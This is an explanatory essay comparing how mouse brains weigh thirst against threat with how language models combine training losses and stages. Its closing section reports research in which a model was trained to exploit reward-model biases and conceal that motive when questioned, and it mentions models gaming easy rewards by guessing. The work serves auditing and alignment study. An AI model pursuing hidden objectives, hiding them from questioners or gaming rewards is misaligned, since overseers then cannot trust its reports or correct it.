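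In one version of the formula, the drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations from the set points. A mouse that is 2 units short of water and 1 unit short of food has a drive of √(16 + 1), or about 4.1. Drinking one unit lowers the drive to √2, or about 1.4, for a reward of 2.7. Eating one unit lowers it only to 4, for a reward of 0.1, so the mouse should drink first. If both needs were at their set points, eating or drinking would overshoot and give a negative reward.

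Hunger also makes water less rewarding. If the mouse is 3 units short of food instead of 1, the same drink earns only 0.8. Yoshida and colleagues report that experimenters have observed this kind of competition between needs in animals. The reward is still one training objective, but because the value of water depends on hunger, it is not a weighted sum of separate scores like the one in Harsanyi's theorem.

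With discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the drive lowest over time. An agent may therefore accept a larger deviation now to avoid a worse one later. In one simulation, an animal learned to shiver when it heard a bell that signalled coming cold, which raised its temperature above the set point before the cold arrived. To someone who didn't know about the cold, this would look like a failure to regulate temperature.

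### A monster beside the water

*Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a conflict much like the one with the predator. On each trial, a door opened and a thirsty mouse could leave a dim shelter to reach a water spout 40 cm away. In some sessions, a "monster" (a toy dinosaur mask that never hurt the mice) stood at the far end of the arena. When the mouse went more than 30 cm from the door, the monster lunged back and forth with a loud roar until the mouse returned to the shelter.

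The first time, all 24 mice crossed the line, and most then fled without drinking. Later in the first session, they increasingly turned back before reaching the line. Over the following sessions, they got the water more often but returned to the shelter as quickly as before. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues infer that the mice had learned to overcome the threat rather than stopped expecting it.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but did not respond to water. The neighbouring dorsolateral striatum showed the reverse pattern. The response in the tail was larger for a big monster than for a small one, and mice with larger responses avoided the monster more often.

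The researchers then destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum in six mice. These mice collected water from the first trial with the monster. They behaved normally when there was no monster, and they still hurried out of its territory, which suggests that they noticed it. A drug that raised dopamine in the tail of the striatum had the opposite effect. Mice given the drug often avoided a small monster, while most mice without it still got the water. So dopamine in this region promotes avoidance even when the animal misses a reward as a result.

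The dopamine acts on two types of neuron, named D1 and D2 after their receptors. Both types became active when the monster was present, but D1 neurons responded more strongly on trials when the mouse gave up, and D2 neurons on trials when it drank. Mice without D1 neurons in the tail avoided the monster less from the first day. Mice without D2 neurons behaved much like normal mice at first but did not improve over the following days.

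Dopamine seems to strengthen the responses of D1 neurons more than those of D2 neurons. When the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release during an unfamiliar sight and sound, D1 neurons responded more strongly, and their response remained strong in the next session. D2 neurons showed no significant change. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that D2 neurons let a mouse overcome a threat while D1 neurons keep a record of it, which would explain why experienced mice drank but still hurried home.

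The tail of the striatum is also where Greenstreet and colleagues found a signal that favours repeating actions. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues do not establish how the tail's role in threat avoidance relates to its role in trained tasks.

### How the brain divides the task

Later work suggests that one dopamine system contributes to both pursuing water and avoiding monsters, so the systems are not simply divided between those two drives. In *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local evaluation*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a similar task and destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum. The mice became worse at both pursuing distant water and avoiding the monster.

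Recordings showed that ventral dopamine tracked how fast the mouse was approaching its current goal, whether water or shelter, so this signal served safety as well as reward. Dopamine in the tail instead tracked how close the monster was and the mouse's orientation to it.

The threat signal also fades with experience. Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* describes a 2026 experiment in which mice smelled three odours, one followed by water, one by a puff of air and one by nothing. The mice first learned to blink at the odour that came before the air puff, then gradually blinked less and began to lick earlier for the water. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded less and less to the puff. When the researchers used light to prevent this decline, the mice adapted more slowly and sought the water less effectively.

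A mouse that flees the monster on Monday and drinks on Thursday may have learned that the monster does no harm, in which case its preferences could be the same as before. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues think the signal may fade both because the mouse now considers the monster less of a threat and because the monster's movements have become easier to predict.

### Does the brain have a common currency?

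Many neuroscientists think the brain measures different goods and dangers on one scale of value, often called a common currency. An animal that trades off water against safety acts as though it had such a scale.

Some recordings support this view. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and worked out the rate at which each monkey would trade one for the other. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired according to the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was. If one drop of the first juice was worth three drops of the second to the monkey, such a neuron would respond about equally to either amount. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues also cite evidence that dopamine neurons in one part of the ventral tegmental area combine good and bad events into one value.

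Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain does not normally represent value on a common scale or use it to choose. Researchers infer values from an animal's choices, then look for neurons whose activity matches them. But a match doesn't establish that the neurons represent value, because other things, such as attention, may vary with value. Hayden and Niv also point out that simple rules can explain many choices without values. They propose instead that animals learn directly which actions to take. A mouse could learn "turn back if the monster is big" without working out how many drops of water a big monster is worth.

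Experiments that switch off brain regions could show where the comparison takes place, if there is one. In *A Selective Cortico‐Limbic Network Organizes Behavior During Reward Seeking Under Threat*, Sierra, Ramirez‐Lugo and colleagues (2026) trained rats to step down from a safe platform and cross a metal grid for a sweet drink, then taught them that stepping onto the grid brought a shock. On the test day the grid was harmless, but the rats could not know this.

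Inactivating the prelimbic cortex, another region at the front of the brain, made thirsty rats step down much sooner. It had no detectable effect on rats that weren't thirsty, so the region may matter mainly when thirst and fear compete. Inactivating the basolateral amygdala reduced avoidance whether or not the rats were thirsty. *Top-down corticostriatal control of adaptive restraint during motivational conflict* also links hesitation under threat to the prelimbic cortex's connection with the nucleus accumbens.

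Inactivating the lateral orbitofrontal cortex made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that every such choice depends on values computed there, but it doesn't rule out a common currency elsewhere in the brain. The task may also have been a weak test of conflict, because in an initial comparison of six thirsty and six sated rats, thirst had no statistically significant effect on any measure of behaviour.

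Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues consider three ways the threat signal might affect a choice. The brain might convert the threat into value and subtract it from the value of the water. It might keep threat and value separate and weigh them differently in different situations. Or the tail might act as a "first responder" that vetoes the approach while other regions are still computing the values. The tail receives sensory information quickly, and its main target connects directly to areas that can trigger avoidance.

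An experimenter could try to separate these possibilities by varying the sizes of the monster and the reward. If the brain converts threat into value, a large enough drink should make up for a bigger monster, and the amount needed should be the same in every setting. If the weights depend on the situation, that amount should change with the setting, even when the mouse's thirst and its estimate of the danger do not. If the tail has a veto, extra water should make no difference above some level of threat.

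A common currency is neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. A mouse with well-tuned rules might make consistent trade-offs without storing any values, while a mouse that compares options on a single scale could be inconsistent if the weight it gave water relative to danger drifted from day to day.

### One network or four modules

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared an agent that merges its needs into one reward with an agent that learns about each need separately. Both were placed in a grid world with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. Each agent had an internal level for each resource, which fell slightly at every step and rose when the agent stood where that resource was. Every level began at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. The agents had to learn while their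 levels fell, in a single run of 30,000 steps.

The first agent was a single neural network that learned from the drive formula in the earlier mouse example. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for bringing one level closer to its set point. Each smaller network estimated the value of moving in each of the four directions. The agent added the four estimates for each direction and usually moved in the direction with the highest total. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable weights in total, and every smaller network received the same information as the single network.

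A learning agent usually has to try some random moves, or it may settle on a poor routine before it finds a better one. The single network did better with a longer initial period of random moves, but the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's choices lead the others to explore. When the water module prevails, the agent goes to places that the food module would not have chosen, and the food module learns from them.

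Halfway through another run, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The single network's control of the other three levels deteriorated and did not clearly recover. The modular agent kept those three levels close to their set points.

The two agents also had different reward formulas, which may explain part of this result. Fixing one level at 20 puts it 15 units above its set point, and this alone makes the single network's drive 225. If another level is 1 unit too low, correcting it now lowers the drive by only about 0.002. Before the change, when all the other levels were at their set points, the same correction would have earned a reward of 1. The modular agent still gets a reward of 1 for it, because each module's reward depends only on its own level. Training a single network on the sum of the four modules' rewards would be a useful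 further comparison.

The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), tested agents in more varied environments. Modular agents again explored without special encouragement, and they coped well with change and with a growing number of conflicting needs. The paper attributes these advantages to exploration and more efficient representations, and suggests that similar pressures may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

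### How adding values can go wrong

Adding the modules' values can also leave an agent doing nothing. Suppose going left earns module A a reward of 1, going right earns module B a reward of 1, and either choice ends the task. The agent can also wait, which earns nothing and leaves both options open. The discount factor is 0.9.

If each module calculates values as though it will control the next action, modules A and B both assign waiting a value of 0.9. A's value is based on going left one step later, and B's is based on going right.

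| Action | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The agent waits because waiting has the highest total. The table is the same at the next step, so the agent waits again and never earns anything. The modules can't both control the agent's action, as in Mahajan and Seymour's example of two juices.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that the agent waits forever whenever the discount factor times the sum of the two rewards is greater than the larger reward. With equal rewards, this happens at any discount factor above 0.5. It can also happen when the rewards are unequal. If going left earned 1.2 instead of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would still value waiting more, at 1.98 to 1.2, so choosing at random between equally good actions would not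 help.

They found the same behaviour in a game like Pac-Man, in which the agent collected fruit in a maze and avoided two ghosts. Each possible fruit position had its own module. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. Every direction led towards some fruit and away from others, and each module calculated its values as if the agent would go to that module's fruit next. With a discount factor of 0.4, the agent collected fruit almost as well as possible. But a low discount factor makes an agent short-sighted, and this agent did much worse when the researchers added random noise to its rewards.

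Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already proposed a remedy, which is to train each module with a method called Sarsa. After each step, a module updates its estimate using the action the agent actually takes next, not the action the module rates highest.

In the example, suppose the agent will go left after waiting. Waiting is then worth 0.9 to module A and nothing to module B, for a total of 0.9. Going left at once is worth 1, so the agent goes left. If the agent will wait forever, waiting is worth nothing to either module, and going left is again better.

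Russell and Zimdars found that this method leads to the best policy for the agent as a whole. Laroche and colleagues proved a similar result for a closely related method. Each module's value for an action is its own reward plus that module's discounted value for the agent's next action. Adding these values across modules gives the total reward plus the discounted total value of the next action. Because the agent always picks the action with the highest total, this is the same equation that defines the best policy for a single learner rewarded with the sum of the modules' rewards.

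The proof requires every module to have full information about the situation. A module that can detect only its own fruit can't reliably predict where the agent will go next, but the method still worked nearly as well as possible in the maze game.

The remedy turns separate learners into an agent with one training objective, but it also makes the modules less independent. The value module A assigns to waiting now depends on how often the agent takes the action module B favors, so a change in one module's rewards can force all the others to relearn their values. The agent could therefore lose some of the robustness that Dulberg and colleagues found. The modules still keep separate values, though, and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use such values in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to explain an agent's choices as trade-offs between types of reward.

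### Many predictors and one verdict

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has proposed a model of the whole brain in which many learned predictions lead to one overall judgement. He developed it partly because he expects future AI systems to work in a similar way.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, begins with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution has largely fixed its circuits, which produce innate reactions and supply the signals that train the rest of the brain.

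In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem can't interpret a learned idea such as "the spout behind the monster", so it relies on hundreds or thousands of predictors in the learning subsystem. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for a sweet taste, goosebumps or fleeing. When a mouse considers going to the spout, the predictors for drinking and for fleeing might both respond. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with information about the body, such as thirst, to produce a single signal called valence, which represents how good or bad the current thought is overall. If valence is high, the thought persists and can direct the muscles, but if it is low, the brain drops the thought and tries another.

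One of the predictors estimates valence itself, but the steering subsystem can override it. Suppose an animal has learned that a cue leads to an unpleasantly salty taste, so the learned estimate of valence is low. If the animal then becomes short of salt, the steering subsystem can combine the prediction that salt is coming with the body's need for salt and make valence high, even though the animal has never enjoyed the taste.

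Byrnes argues that the brain needs a single final signal because it can consider only one full thought at a time. It can compare simple options side by side, but he argues that a full thought involves activity across most of the cortex, so two of them would need the same neurons in different patterns. He cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, in which the hippocampus represented first one path and then the other. At each moment the brain must either keep the current thought or replace it, and that decision requires one overall evaluation, however many predictions contribute to it.

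On Byrnes's account, the two subsystems are not rival agents. He argues that a hunger striker's desire for freedom comes from innate drives, just as the urge to eat does, but by a longer route through learning, and that both desires affect the same valence signal. The striker might still feel that reason is fighting an animal urge.

A single verdict would explain how an animal settles on one action, but the animal might still not have one stable goal. The steering subsystem could weigh thirst against danger differently from one hour to the next, in ways that no fixed set of preferences would explain.

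Adam Marblestone, who helped propose in 2016 that the brain has many cost functions, reviews the evidence for the model in Asterisk. He is sympathetic to it but calls it "far from validated in its details". A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the model places most of the innate machinery. Other researchers have found circuits in the hypothalamus that affect mating and seeking company. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, so the brain can compute rewards from what it has learned.

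Most of this evidence supports many specialized teaching signals, but it bears much less on whether they all feed into one valence signal. The tail of the striatum may be a counterexample to a single valence signal, if it can trigger avoidance before the rest of the brain has evaluated the situation. Byrnes's model allows for innate reflexes, so it could accommodate this, but then valence would not settle every conflict.

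The ventral dopamine signal that Green and colleagues recorded is a candidate for something like valence, since it followed the mouse's current goal, whether that was water or shelter. But their recordings don't show whether the signal helped determine the goal or only tracked progress once the mouse had chosen. To test this, an experimenter could briefly raise the signal while a mouse hesitated at the edge of the monster's territory. If the signal acts as valence, the mouse should become more likely to carry out whichever plan it is considering at that moment, including going home. If it represents only the attraction of water, the mouse should always become more likely to go forward.

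## How do mixed losses and training stages shape a language model?

A thirsty mouse has to weigh water against danger each time it acts, but developers settle much of the conflict between a language model's objectives in advance, when they choose its losses and rewards, decide how to combine them, and order the training stages.

### One pipeline from start to finish

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of their training. One of them, Olmo 3 Think 32B, has about 32 billion weights and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

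Its developers first pretrained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learned to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss for a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The developers then trained the model with the same loss function on 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code and reasoning, and on another 100 billion that included many long documents. Its average score on maths tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7 in the first of these phases and fell to 61.4 in the second, so a change of data can undo part of an earlier gain even when the loss function stays the same.

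Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same loss to good answers. The developers used about 2.25 million examples, mostly of maths, code and instruction following. Other language models wrote many of the answers.

The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), used 200,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the "chosen" answer came from a model with 32 billion weights and the "rejected" answer from a much weaker one with 0.6 billion. The loss for a pair is

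loss = −log σ(β × (log ratio for the chosen answer − log ratio for the rejected answer))

Each ratio is the model's current probability of writing that answer divided by its probability at the start of the stage. β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model becomes twice as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

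The choice of loss mattered. In a test on a smaller model, more SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL) on about 105,000 prompts. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a scoring method suited to the task gave each answer a reward. A maths answer got 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Code was rewarded for passing tests, and an answer to a prompt with exact instructions got 1 only if it followed all of them. Another language model scored chat answers between 0 and 1. The update made answers more likely if they scored above the average for their prompt and less likely if below.

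The table gives four of the model's scores. The last column comes from a later version, for which the developers continued RL on the same data from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
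| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved the model's chat but slightly worsened its ability to follow exact instructions. RL improved its ability to follow exact instructions but worsened its chat, and by the end of the longer run, the model had lost all the chat improvement from DPO.

Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a smaller model when they used RL on exact instructions alone. Training on a mixture of all the tasks avoided it, because the chat judge continued to reward well-formed answers. The mixture also produced lower rewards during training but equal or better test scores, which suggests that it made it harder for the model to exploit the quirks of any one reward. But the larger model's chat score fell even though it was also trained on a mixture.

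The RL stage has roughly one training objective, the average reward across all prompts. Each kind of prompt has its own kind of reward, and the number of prompts of that kind determines how much its reward counts in the average.

### From several rewards to one update

Combining rewards is harder when one answer has to meet several criteria. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates a group of answers to one prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the totals are. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Backpropagation then turns this one number into a separate change for each weight.

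Suppose a group of two answers is scored on two criteria, each worth 1. One answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one. Their totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer meets both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2. Its distance from the average and the standard deviation both double, so it gets the same advantage as when it met only one.

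*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. In the example, an answer that meets one criterion still gets +0.71, but an answer that meets both gets +1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

They first compared the two methods on tool use, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, against 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. In maths, they gave one reward for correct answers and another for answers of no more than 4,000 tokens. Before training, a small reasoning model solved 29.8% of the competition problems and exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. GRPO cut the overlong answers to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%, while GDPO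 cut them to 6.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4%. With larger models the differences were smaller, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some tests. Other developers have since adopted GDPO, for example to train the search model in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

Normalizing each criterion's reward separately changes how much the criteria count relative to each other. Suppose two of four answers meet only criterion A, one meets only criterion B, and the last meets neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives 0.37 to each answer that meets A and 0.63 to the one that meets B, because B is rarer in this group. If the model later meets B more often than A, the answers that meet A get the larger advantage.

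Updates with these shifting rates can still follow the gradient of a single function. With pass-or-fail criteria and very large groups, separate normalization multiplies the gradient of each pass rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 3.3 at 10%. The result is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Apart from the final rescaling, the updates therefore follow the gradient of that quantity summed over all criteria and prompts, and they pass the symmetry test. GRPO's updates on the summed reward generally fail it, and neither method follows the gradient of the plain sum of rewards that the developers wrote down.

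A simpler fix is to subtract the average and skip the division, as the Olmo 3 developers did. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Amazon to search the web, and another language model scored its answers between 0 and 1. They point out that when one answer in a group of 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the others by 1 point or by 0.1, even though a gap of 0.1 may just be noise in the judge's scores. They compared two runs that differed only in the division, and the run without it scored higher on held-out questions at every comparison (55.8 to 64.8, against 49.7 to 58.7).

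Removing the division, the simpler repair, helped with one noisy score but failed in Liu and colleagues' tool-use task, which had two rewards of different kinds. Without the division, 0% of the model's answers had the required format. They attribute this to unstable training.

The weights that developers assign to rewards also don't reliably determine the trade-off a model learns. In the maths experiments, the small reasoning model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, because short answers are easier to produce than correct ones, and its accuracy dropped. With a larger model, Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 made little difference to how often answers ran over the limit. They saw a clear change only at 0.25.

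Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the larger model's accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Chang and colleagues also found that an easy reward could crowd out a hard one. They had to drop a bonus for putting the final answer in a box because the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

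### When gradients conflict

Suppose a model has only two weights. The direction that shortens its answers fastest is (4, −1), meaning the first weight rises by 4 for every 1 that the second falls. The direction that improves correctness fastest is (−1, 2). To see whether the directions conflict, we multiply matching entries and add: 4 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −6. The result is negative, so a small step in either direction makes the other score worse.

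If the two rewards have equal weight, the update follows the sum of the directions, (3, 1). Per unit of step size, brevity improves by 4 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 11 and correctness changes by −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1. The total reward improves while correctness gets worse, as happened early in the maths runs. If we halve the weight on brevity, the update becomes (1, 1.5) and both rewards improve, brevity by 2.5 and correctness by 2.

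Conflicting gradients are not evidence that a system has two training objectives. Where the sum of two scores is highest, the scores' gradients must cancel, because otherwise a small step would raise the sum further. A model trained successfully on one combined objective therefore ends up with two gradients that point in opposite directions, unless both are zero.

Conflict can still make learning slow or unstable, and several recent developers avoid it by training specialists separately. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech recognizer built from three experts, for general speech, dialects and context-dependent words. Training each expert alone reduced interference between the tasks. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model built from twelve experts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes adding specialists to a process that had relied on successive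 RL stages.

All three projects combine the specialists through on-policy distillation. A student model writes an answer, and at each token a specialist supplies its own probabilities for the next token. Training then shifts the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. *Open-MOPD* (2026) covers maths, code and instruction following, and uses a label on each prompt to choose which specialist teaches the student.

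The student then has one training objective, to match the specialist assigned to each prompt, though no single reward trained all the specialists. Assigning only one specialist per prompt could matter for safety. The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines an expert in carrying out long tasks with a separately trained expert in alignment. If each prompt were assigned to only one of them, the student would learn from only that expert, even on prompts that called for both.

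### Why a sequence of stages is not a sum of losses

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 2. One loss is lowest when the weight is 0, and another, equally steep, is lowest when it is 4. Training on the sum leaves the weight at 2. Training on the first loss and then the second moves it to 0 and then to 4, or to somewhere in between if the developers stop the second stage early. Between 0 and 2, the weight moves down in the first stage and back up in the second. No function of the weight can decrease in both directions, so no single function decreases throughout training.

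A later training stage doesn't always erase the effects of an earlier one. Suppose a model has two weights, and the later loss is lowest whenever they add up to 4. If the earlier stage left them at 0 and 0, gradient descent moves them to 2 and 2. If it left them at 3 and −1, they move to 4 and 0. Both results minimize the later loss, and the earlier stage determined which one the model reached. Earlier training could similarly influence which goal a model ends up with when several goals fit the later training equally well.

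Olmo 3 provides an example of this influence. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same RL recipe on two versions of their smaller model. The version that went straight from SFT to RL reached an average score of 71.9, and the one that went through DPO before RL reached 74.1, though each figure comes from one run.

The stages are also linked through their losses. The DPO loss contains the model's probabilities at the start of the stage, so the full objective isn't fixed until the previous stage has finished. Many RL methods likewise include a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

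However, a training stage need not start from the previous stage's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained by alternating SFT and RL. The first SFT stage taught readable reasoning, RL then improved the reasoning, a second SFT stage added skills such as writing, and a final RL stage targeted helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the second SFT stage started again from the pretrained model. Anything learned in the earlier stages could therefore reach the final model only through the training answers that the earlier model helped produce.

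Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air in eight successive stages and report scores along the way. They put most of the rewards that a program can check in the early stages and saved the learned reward model for last, to give the language model less time to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. They point out that this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same weights.

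Most of the gains still lasted to the end of training. The score for following exact instructions was 94.5 after the stage that targeted it and 95.4 at the end. The score on BrowseComp, a test of web search, went from 37.2 to 37.1. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the coding stage raised the score from 65.6 to 67.8, but the finished model scored 65.6 again. A change this small may be noise, because the same version of the model scored 71.1 and 73.4 in two evaluations on the same science test.

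### Which stage sets a model's values?

Test scores measure a model's skills, but its values might change differently during training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

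Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's answers quickly. Training a Llama model with 3 billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Each shift was in the direction its dataset leaned, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' creators had meant them to teach general helpfulness, not opinions.

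The researchers then applied three preference methods, including DPO, to standard datasets of chosen and rejected answers. They describe the effect on values as minimal, which seems too strong because one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. Still, the chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in style, so they provided little training signal for changing the model's opinions.

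To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO, an RL method that penalizes departures from the starting model, had almost no effect in either direction, though a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Whether a later training stage changes a model's expressed values thus depends on both how the paired answers differ and how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point.

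Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models. The SFT-only and released models behaved similarly on tests that included moral dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat on a programming task. The researchers don't extend the claim to other model families. One reader objected that Gemini's safety RL might be weak, and another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining alone.

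The Olmo 3 scores are a reason to take the first objection seriously. The longer RL run raised the safety score from 68.8 to 83.6, although safety was not a task category in the RL data. RL can evidently change safety behaviour substantially, at least on these tests.

Even when SFT causes a trait, the source may be hard to find in the data. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

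A model may also revert toward what it learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) measures how well a model retains a dataset by how well it can compress it, which depends on how well it predicts the text. When further training disturbs the model, its compression of a large dataset changes less than its compression of a small one. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment training, so the model tends to keep what it learned in pretraining and lose its alignment. This effect, called elasticity, grew with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. The theory assumes that the data are distributed in a particular way, and the study did not test the effect systematically over the whole course of training.

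Elasticity is consistent with the finding that SFT sets expressed values early. A small dataset can quickly change a model's answers, and the change can last through later stages that don't train against it, but training against it may reverse it just as quickly.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

| | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Many signals at once, which may change as the animal develops | One stage after another, though a stage may mix several rewards |
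| Reach | Different signals to different regions | Almost any weight can change in any stage |
| Duration | Throughout life | Usually until release |
| Bodily needs | Hunger and thirst change what a reward is worth | None |

The starting point matters for language models as well as for mice. Early biases predicted which strategy Liebana and colleagues' mice settled on, and the Olmo 3 model that went through DPO before RL ended up different from the one that did not.

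SFT also resembles habit formation. DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage trained a model to imitate selected answers from a version that had been through RL. Like the action prediction error in mice, this kind of imitation can preserve a behaviour after its reward is gone.

The parallel is weaker for which parts learn. Researchers can silence the tail of the striatum, where the action prediction error acts, but switching off one layer of a language model would not undo its RL stage. This is a difference of degree, though, since Bhatia and colleagues cite evidence that preference training may change only small subnetworks, and some models, including Rufus-Air, use only a fraction of their weights for any one token.

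Specialist models look more like modules, but only during training. After distillation, only one network remains, so there are no separate specialists whose demands could be weighed when the model acts. Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent kept its modules, so its robustness is not evidence that a distilled model would be similarly robust.

The comparison with animals is weakest for bodily needs. During training, a difficulty filter can resemble satiety, as when Chang and colleagues dropped problems that their model already solved more than 80% of the time. But a mouse that takes more risks for water in the afternoon than in the morning may simply be thirstier, and a released model with fixed weights has no such need that grows while it works. If the model makes different trade-offs in two conversations, the difference has to come from the text it was given or from randomness in how it picks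 words.

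## Can many narrow training signals produce one broad motive?

In Olmo 3, training on one kind of task could raise one score and lower another. But some training changes behaviour much more widely than its examples suggest. A language model that learns dozens of small habits, or a single bad one, can start to act as if one motive were behind its behaviour. Researchers have produced this effect both deliberately and unexpectedly.

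### A motive built in on purpose

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Sam Marks and others at Anthropic, describes a model that the researchers gave a secret motive so that four teams could try to find it. The motive was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then collected its answers to ordinary prompts. For most of these answers, a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) told the model to maximize its reward-model score. They gave each answer a point for every bias it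 exploited, and used DPO to train the model to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. Finally, they trained the model to hide its motive when questioned.

The documents described all the biases, but the researchers kept five of them out of the DPO data. After DPO, the model exploited those five more often too. Separately learned habits would not explain the increase, because DPO had never rewarded exploiting those five.

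The result depended on the training loss. When the researchers used SFT on the high-scoring answers instead, the model exploited the trained biases more than before but the held-out ones less. They suspect that some of these answers did not use a held-out bias where they could have, and that SFT taught the model to copy the omission. DPO trains the model only on the difference between two answers, and the low-scoring answer usually exploited no biases either, so the omission would not be reinforced.

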